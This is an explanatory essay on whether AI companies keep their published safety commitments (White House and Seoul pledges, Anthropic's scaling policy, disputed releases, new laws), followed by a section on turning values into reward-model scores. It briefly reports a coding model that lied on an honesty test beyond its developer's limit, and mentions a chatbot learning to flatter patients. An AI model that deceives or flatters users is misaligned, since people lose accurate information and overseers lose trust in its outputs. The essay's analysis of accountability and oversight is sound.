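An observer can roughly estimate how likely a company is to be committed, given that it has done something costly. Suppose that 30% of companies are committed, that 80% of those would turn down a certain contract, and that 20% of the others would turn it down for other reasons. Out of 100 companies, 24 committed ones and 14 others would refuse. A company that refuses therefore has about a 63% chance of being committed, which is roughly double the initial 30% but far from proof.

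Investigators can also learn much more from the few occasions when following the rules meant missing a deadline or losing a customer. A selectively committed ethics office behaves well whenever that is convenient, so a long record of easy decisions is weak evidence that its commitment is real.

### Are AI principles useless?

Some critics think looking for sincere commitments is misguided. Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that AI principles in general are useless because they are meaningless, isolated and toothless.

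Munn argues that AI ethics principles are meaningless because a company can define their terms to suit products it has already planned. The oil and gas industry, for example, promotes its use of AI as "sustainable". The principles are isolated because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join companies that mostly ignore it. Munn cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI, in which everyone agreed that ethics was important but nobody said their development work took it into account. The principles are also toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. Munn adds that they do harm by drawing money and expertise away from better work.

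Five companies are a small sample, but the result fits the earlier finding that professional codes change little unless organisations enforce them. The claim about wasted resources is the weakest part of the argument because Munn gives no figures for what principles cost or what else the money would have paid for.

Defenders of ethical guidelines have replied that this argument relies on bad examples. Some guidelines contain dozens of specific requirements, including that developers weigh a system's accuracy against how easily people can explain its decisions. Even a vague heading like "fairness" can be useful, because some reasonable measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible in many situations. A guideline cannot require all of them, but it can require developers to choose one and explain why. Defenders also point out that many guidelines already include the remedies Munn recommends,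 such as transparency, audits and consulting the groups most affected. Of the 84 guidelines that Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed in 2019, 73 included transparency.

This is a good answer to the charge that guidelines are all vague, but it doesn't show that companies follow them, because seventy-three documents can include calls for transparency without any company becoming more transparent.

The defenders say enforcement is a separate problem, for law or certification to solve. It does not require better principles. If the careless chatbot company expected to pay $12 million in fines for breaking its published principles, publishing them would leave it $3 million worse off, while the careful company would still gain $9 million. The same document would then be a credible signal. The CE mark on many products sold in Europe works roughly this way. Manufacturers often certify their own products,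 but a false declaration can get them into legal trouble.

Munn's remedies also need principles. One is an audit procedure that lets developers check at each stage how well their work matches the organisation's principles, which would be pointless if those principles were meaningless. Munn therefore has a strong case only for the narrower claim that principles are useless on their own.

### When the accusation is unfair

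Bietti traces ethics bashing to critics mistaking ethics for a communications strategy, an alternative to political representation and organising, or ivory-tower theorising about practical problems. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of questioning any practice, so critics can use it to challenge a company's ethics board as readily as the company can use it to defend the board. Critics already rely on moral philosophy when they accuse a company of ethics washing, because deciding whether an overstatement is trivial or serious means weighing the harm it could do. Green (2021) similarly thinks the real dispute is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it.

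In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject talk of ethical AI use for a different reason. They argue that people who acknowledge the technology's harms but defend its "responsible" use end up excusing companies that behave badly. They would object to what a company sells even if it kept every promise it made, so their criticism is not an accusation of ethics washing. They also advise readers to examine their own values and ask whether using these products supports those values, which is close to what Bietti means by ethics.

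Harcourt warns against "us-washing", which means blaming AI for human faults. He once noticed a sign on a railway station's cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who order one another to smile should not be surprised that they have also built chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved, and that consumers share the responsibility because they want such things. This is a useful corrective to treating AI as an outside enemy, but it spreads responsibility too widely to settle a particular case, because customers did not write the company's safety pledge, even if they wanted a sympathetic chatbot.

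Accusations of safetywashing are especially easy to misuse because people disagree about what would make AI safe. An early warning about safetywashing, posted in an online forum for people concerned about catastrophic risks, listed tactics such as choosing a convenient definition of safety or publicising a safety team with little power. One reader objected that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions or how it treats animals, but cannot say objectively that an AI company's approach to safety is wrong. People could use the word to attack researchers who sincerely think that bias or faulty medical diagnoses deserve more attention than human extinction. The person who replied agreed that this was a danger, but distinguished those researchers from people who find extinction risks too hard, work on bias instead and call it "safety". Both liked the idea of narrower terms, such as "existential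 safety".

Critics can avoid much of this dispute over priorities by comparing a company only with its own claims. A company that describes a fall in biased answers as exactly that has not misled anyone. If it presents the same result as progress against catastrophic risks, the charge of safetywashing is fair whichever problem matters more.

### Evidence that could clear a company

If a critic treats every launch as proof of bad faith and every delay as public relations, no company can answer the charge. Investigators can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would count in a company's favour as well as against it.

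Suppose a company that sells hospital chatbots says its ethics office reviews every release. Records of releases that skipped review when deadlines were tight would support the charge of ethics washing. So would an office with three people for 200 releases, or contracts that barred staff from complaining. The charge would be hard to sustain if the office had blocked or changed releases at real expense, the product teams had complied, and former staff who were free to speak confirmed this.

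An ethics office that has never refused a project is harder to judge. It may approve everything it receives, or engineers may know its standards so well that they fix problems before they submit anything. Early drafts would help tell these cases apart, since engineers who take the office's rules seriously should change their designs before the review. Refusals can also mislead, because a company might let the office reject a product it already planned to cancel.

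An honest company may have good reasons to keep some of these records confidential, but it could still let an independent auditor read them and publish a conclusion. A company would have much more to lose from a thorough audit if its ethics office did not work, so its willingness to allow one is some evidence of commitment.

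## Have AI companies kept their published safety commitments?

Outsiders have rarely seen the internal records needed to determine whether an AI company kept its safety promises. Researchers have mostly compared the promises with what companies publish, while journalists and watchdog groups have looked closely at particular releases. This evidence shows that companies have kept some promises even when that required real sacrifices, but that four leading companies have weakened one of their strongest promises, a pledge to stop if a model became too dangerous.

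### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report on the models' limits and protect the models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

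In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30), and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. The researchers gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks and press reports. A company with excellent security that never mentioned it in public would score zero on security. Yet only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

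The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. On watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-made media, companies averaged 92%, partly because those with no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

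The lowest average was for securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored at zero in the first and 100% in the second. Low scores need not mean poor security, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief, and some signatories hardly develop models. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

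Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 76% before discussion. They had to decide for themselves what counted as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy", so the scores depend partly on their interpretation.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. To earn it, a company needed documents showing that its team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. OpenAI, which had disbanded its superalignment team that May, did not earn it. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies that want customers would report this anyway. The scores therefore do not measure how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

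### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, also allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

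The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of these to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish one. The list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests which companies these were. Six, including Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had published nothing that qualified. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

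The deadline seems to have had some effect. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders and published a fuller version six months after the deadline.

A framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and that of the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by following the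 industry's own standards.

The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and they come from a risk-management scheme that one of the researchers had helped to write. They also cover only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company whose document lacked detail would score badly. But vague wording makes commitments easier to keep. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise by considering one briefly and deciding against it.

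Few frameworks assign anyone independent to check compliance. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, organized under 37 indicators. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best.

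| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The grades are expert judgments. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only averages, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios' report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The indicators also reflect these concerns. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

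Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself, which release their models' weights so that customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral still had no published framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments.

A company can get a bad grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got an F but never signed the Seoul commitments. The index's most useful finding for this question is that the companies at the top, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. In some cases, they did so by making their conduct depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this without relying on the reviewers' judgment by comparing old and new versions of the documents.

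### Breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting a rule

Suppose a hospital promises that a doctor will review every new version of its chatbot before patients use it. The hospital breaks the promise if it releases a new version without a review. It reinterprets the promise if it says the latest change was too small to count as a new version. It rewrites the promise if it withdraws its commitment before skipping the review. Patients get an unreviewed chatbot in every case, but critics can prove a breach only if the hospital agrees with them about what the promise means and accepts that it still applies.

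AI companies write and interpret their own frameworks, so clear breaches are rare. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two disputed releases from February 2026. The account comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, and is openly critical of the companies.

One dispute concerns the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. Later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's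 standard.

OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI correctly described what it had meant, its reading would allow a model to be capable of long-range autonomy without triggering the safeguards, because OpenAI, by its own account, had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. As Zhang and colleagues note, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed and switched on stricter protections as a precaution.

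The other dispute concerns Google's 12 February upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of the upgraded Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further safety tests and that their results supported the release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, with its own safety document. Gallagher infers from this that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

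That inference is plausible but unproven. Google may have kept its promise, since it had committed to running evaluations and says it ran them. Its first answer is still hard to reconcile with the framework, because a large rise in performance calls for new evaluations regardless of the underlying model. Without published results, outsiders had only the company's word that the model was safe.

xAI came closer to a plain breach in 2025, when it released a coding model that lied more often on the MASK test than its own framework allowed, but it too argued that the limit did not apply to that kind of model.

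### Google's weapons pledge

When a company rewrites a rule, there is usually less dispute about what happened. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone video for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025.

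Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the company's reasons at the time. They wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law instead of ruling out particular uses.

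Google might be right that democracies should have AI weapons. But states were already rivals when it made its pledge in 2018, so its argument for dropping the pledge was also an argument against making it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gave up earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

Removing a pledge publicly is more honest than quietly ignoring it. It also weakens the charge of ethics washing, since Google stopped claiming a restriction it no longer accepted. However, customers and employees who chose Google partly because of the pledge had no say in the change, and they could not have known from the original wording that the pledge would last only seven years.

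### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and it became the template for other companies' frameworks. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to put matching safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

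Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot commit to following them alone. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts will review the risk reports in certain circumstances.

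Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier, so the world might end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that governments have been slow to act and that some of the safeguards it once envisaged may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that no company could yet protect its model weights from the most capable state attackers.

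Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

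Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea of such policies and led the work on version 3.0, writes more frankly about them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the company would have had to pause or slow down alone. He says this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he felt it and wanted it gone.

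This is a serious argument against strict pledges. If a company must stop whenever its own tests show danger, it has a strong motive to design tests that avoid finding it. Removing that requirement may lead the company to report risks more honestly. The obvious alternative is to keep the requirement and have somebody else run the tests, but Karnofsky also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because the evidence of danger is still too uncertain to persuade other people and the pause would look like a false alarm.

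Gallagher quotes a simpler reason that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave TIME. Kaplan said the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy describes a collective action problem, which implies that companies would all prefer to slow down together but cannot trust one another to do it. Karnofsky thinks instead that some competitors would treat a pause by others as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise by Anthropic to slow down if others did would not get those competitors to slow down, and only governments could.

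TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the change broke the company's commitments. METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In July 2024, the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns.

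Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, including where rivals did not make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression of a firmer commitment. Anthropic announced and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. On the evidence so far, it changed the rule before the rule would have required a pause, and there is no known case of it failing to pause when the old version required it.

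While it lasted, the pledge to pause helped give Anthropic a reputation as the most careful of the leading companies. But Karnofsky now writes that no frontier company will make a significant pause on its own because of a policy like this, and that bringing about such a pause was never a core goal. If Anthropic's leaders thought the same in 2023, the pledge signalled a readiness to stop that the company did not have. In that case, the pledge would fit the behavioural definition of ethics washing, though the rest of the policy would not, because it did change what Anthropic built.

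Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

### Promises that cost something

The best example of a change caused by Anthropic's policy is the company's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, because it took work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities. The classifiers also blocked some legitimate requests and annoyed customers. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter and is unsure whether the result justified all the effort, but a symbolic policy would lack this kind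 of influence on other departments.

In 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is much stronger evidence of commitment than the published limits were, because a company that held those limits only for show would have had good reason to agree to the Pentagon's demand.

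Keeping a commitment to limit military uses does not show that the limits were adequate. Journalists later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether its model had played a part in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic may well have kept its rule, but people who heard that it restricted military uses might have assumed it would at least know what those uses were.

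OpenAI also accepted delays in 2026. It twice paused part of its training, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These decisions are evidence that safety can outweigh a launch date. They are harder to assess than a lost contract, because OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and decided when to resume.

### What the law now requires

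Lawmakers have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most advanced models. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

| | Framework | Reports of serious incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish one and follow it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
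| RAISE Act | Publish one and implement it | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | Give the EU's AI Office one with measurable tiers of risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | July 2025 (publication) |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the EU code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

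SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework, a large change from 2023. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher points out that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year by early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in under half an hour. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Fines this small will not deter a company from a valuable launch, though a public finding that it broke the law might.

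Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what counts as a violation. GPT-5.3-Codex came out about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, so the argument over what OpenAI's framework means could have legal consequences. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, a prosecutor would have almost nothing to enforce.

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and concludes that Anthropic responded to the law by minimising its commitments.

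Anthropic says it uses separate documents because it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the most severe risks, and because laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. This is reasonable, and the compliance framework does set out how Anthropic will detect and report serious incidents. But the arrangement was also convenient for Anthropic, because if the compliance framework is the document that counts under SB 53, the company could, two months later, withdraw its pledge to pause without risking a fine.

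Lawsuits are another way to hold companies to what they say. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, and one family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

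These are allegations, and courts may reject them. But in a case about misleading claims, the court can compare what the company told the public with how its product behaved, regardless of what the company chose to write in its safety framework. It can also order the company to hand over internal documents that no scorecard has been able to use.

### Who should write the standards?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had met them, and that companies report their progress, perhaps within six months. This would make the existing system easier to check, but companies would still be reporting on themselves.

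Independent auditors could check those reports. But Gallagher argues that an audit is only as good as the standard it applies. An auditor who asked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little. Auditors may also be only partly independent. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic will choose its own reviewers, though it promises to pick people without major conflicts of interest and to let them criticise it publicly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have offered to pay their outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute considers a limit on their independence.

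Some people would rather leave the standards to the companies for now. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, since the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know which rules are best. Anthropic's experience lends this some support. The company knew its models better than any legislator could, yet within three years it had decided that several of its own rules were unworkable.

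Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write the technical rules but thinks companies should not write them either. In American accounting, a private nonprofit board of experts writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees it. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, then license and supervise competing private bodies that would work out how to achieve them. No such system exists yet. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

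Anthropic also writes in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. These third parties would have more trouble measuring safety than accountants usually have counting money. Anthropic's own scientists could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold that the company itself had written. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that the tests measured the danger they were meant to detect.

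## How is a human value turned into a number?

To turn a value into a score, the designers of a safety test have to decide what the value means, choose something they can observe, collect judgments about it, combine those judgments and interpret the total. An auditor who wants to know whether the test measures the right thing has to retrace these steps. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this process always involves assumptions, which people should state and test before using the scores.

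### Naming the value

Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to be helpful. "Helpful" could mean that patients like the answers, understand them or recover sooner, and each meaning needs a different test.

AI researchers often treat values as measurable without defining them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", although 90% treated them as measurable. They also found that 82% used people's preferences as a proxy for their values. The 82% figure partly reflects the sample, which came from papers citing four influential works, mostly on training models with human feedback. The 79% figure is approximate because the readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

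Even a careful definition of a value may conflict with other definitions of it. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants with a high-risk label were equally likely to reoffend.

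Both claims can be true at once. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended (10 of 50), and only 5% in the second (4 of 80). Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagree about values, and that arguing in mathematical terms hides the choice between those values from the people it affects most.

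### Choosing what to observe

The hospital cannot observe helpfulness, so it might count thumbs-up clicks or ask nurses to choose between two answers. Any such measure leaves something out. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring socioeconomic status by income, which would understate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income.

Collecting more data reduces some errors but not others. If a ruler sometimes reads high and sometimes low, the average of many readings will be close to a person's true height. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would not remove that error. Nurses who are impressed by long answers would cause the same kind of error in a helpfulness score.

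In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for relabelling a convenient quantity as the quality they want to measure. For example, language models represent texts as lists of numbers, and researchers have measured the distance between these lists and called it novelty or creativity. But the distance also grows when the topic, length or style changes. Li and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions or interventions, nobody can separate the intended quality from these other influences.

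One of their remedies is to rewrite a text so that it loses the quality being measured but keeps everything else, then compare the scores. The hospital could remove the useful advice from a good answer but keep its length and kind tone. If the score barely fell, it would mostly be measuring tone.

### Checking the measure

A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, and it is hard to believe that the teaching changed that much. Reliability is not enough, though, since a helpfulness score that only counted words would be perfectly reliable without measuring helpfulness.

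Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven kinds of validity. The table applies them to the hospital's score.

| Validity | Question | A way the score could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An answer with a dangerous dose gets top marks |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Raters judge the tone but cannot check the facts |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Senior doctors rank the answers differently |
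| Discriminant | Does it avoid tracking other constructs? | Scores depend mostly on length |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Patients who got high-scoring answers make just as many mistakes with their medicine |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | Answers full of jargon score as well with lay patients as plain ones |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The chatbot learns to flatter patients |

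Some of these checks can mislead. Two groups of nurses who both favour long answers will agree, so the score will seem to have convergent validity. A measure can also be accurate and still do harm. For example, if a builder sets a kitchen counter by the owner's exact standing height, the counter will be useless to an owner who uses a wheelchair.

### From votes to scores

Developers often train a reward model by showing raters two answers to the same question and asking which is better. To turn the choices into scores, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

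P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that A wins is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The calculation also works in reverse, from votes to scores. The probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins equals exp(rA − rB), so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of that ratio. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

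A reward model learns from thousands of pairs of answers. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' votes as closely as possible. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. The gaps also have to add up. If A beats B with 60% of the vote and B beats C with 60%, A's score should be 0.81 higher than C's, and A should beat C with about 69%. If A gets only 55% against C, the model does not fit these raters.

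*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out one group of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the biases are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, with the same spread for everyone. Under these assumptions, people who disagree are judging the same underlying quality with different biases.

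### What a 60% majority can mean

A gap of 0.41 could come from very different groups of people. Every rater might lean slightly towards A and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose A while 40% always choose B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes between two options cannot distinguish these cases, however many votes there are. The same votes could also come from a group in which 20% firmly prefer A and everyone else has no preference and guesses.

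Saravanan and colleagues show that changing the procedure to ask the same rater twice and let raters abstain would separate the cases. The table gives the expected results for a large population.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | The same rater gives two different answers | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 60–40 to A | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
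| 20% always choose A, 80% guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The differences matter because each population calls for a different response. If everyone slightly prefers A, the chatbot can give answer A. If there are two groups with firm, opposing preferences, it might ask users which kind of answer they want. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and it assumes that raters' first answers don't influence their second. Real people may repeat answers they remember, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

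Real raters often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two collections of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters of taste or interpretation, such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. In one example, raters had to choose between a 356-word reply and a 53-word reply to a user who had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift.

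When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these data, the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed. One cause is that developers usually take a majority vote first, which turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous win for A. The formula gives no finite gap for a unanimous win. Training on every vote should help in principle, because the formula would then give a smaller gap for a divided pair than for an agreed one. It made the models less confident overall, but their scores still did not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

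### Majorities that go in a circle

With three answers, scores can fail to show a clear majority preference on every pair. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, yet all three answers can get the same score.

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | A |
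| Rater 2 | B | B | C |
| Rater 3 | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority alone would imply a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. But if A is 0.69 above B and B is 0.69 above C, then A is 1.39 above C, while most raters prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. Each answer won three of its six votes, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

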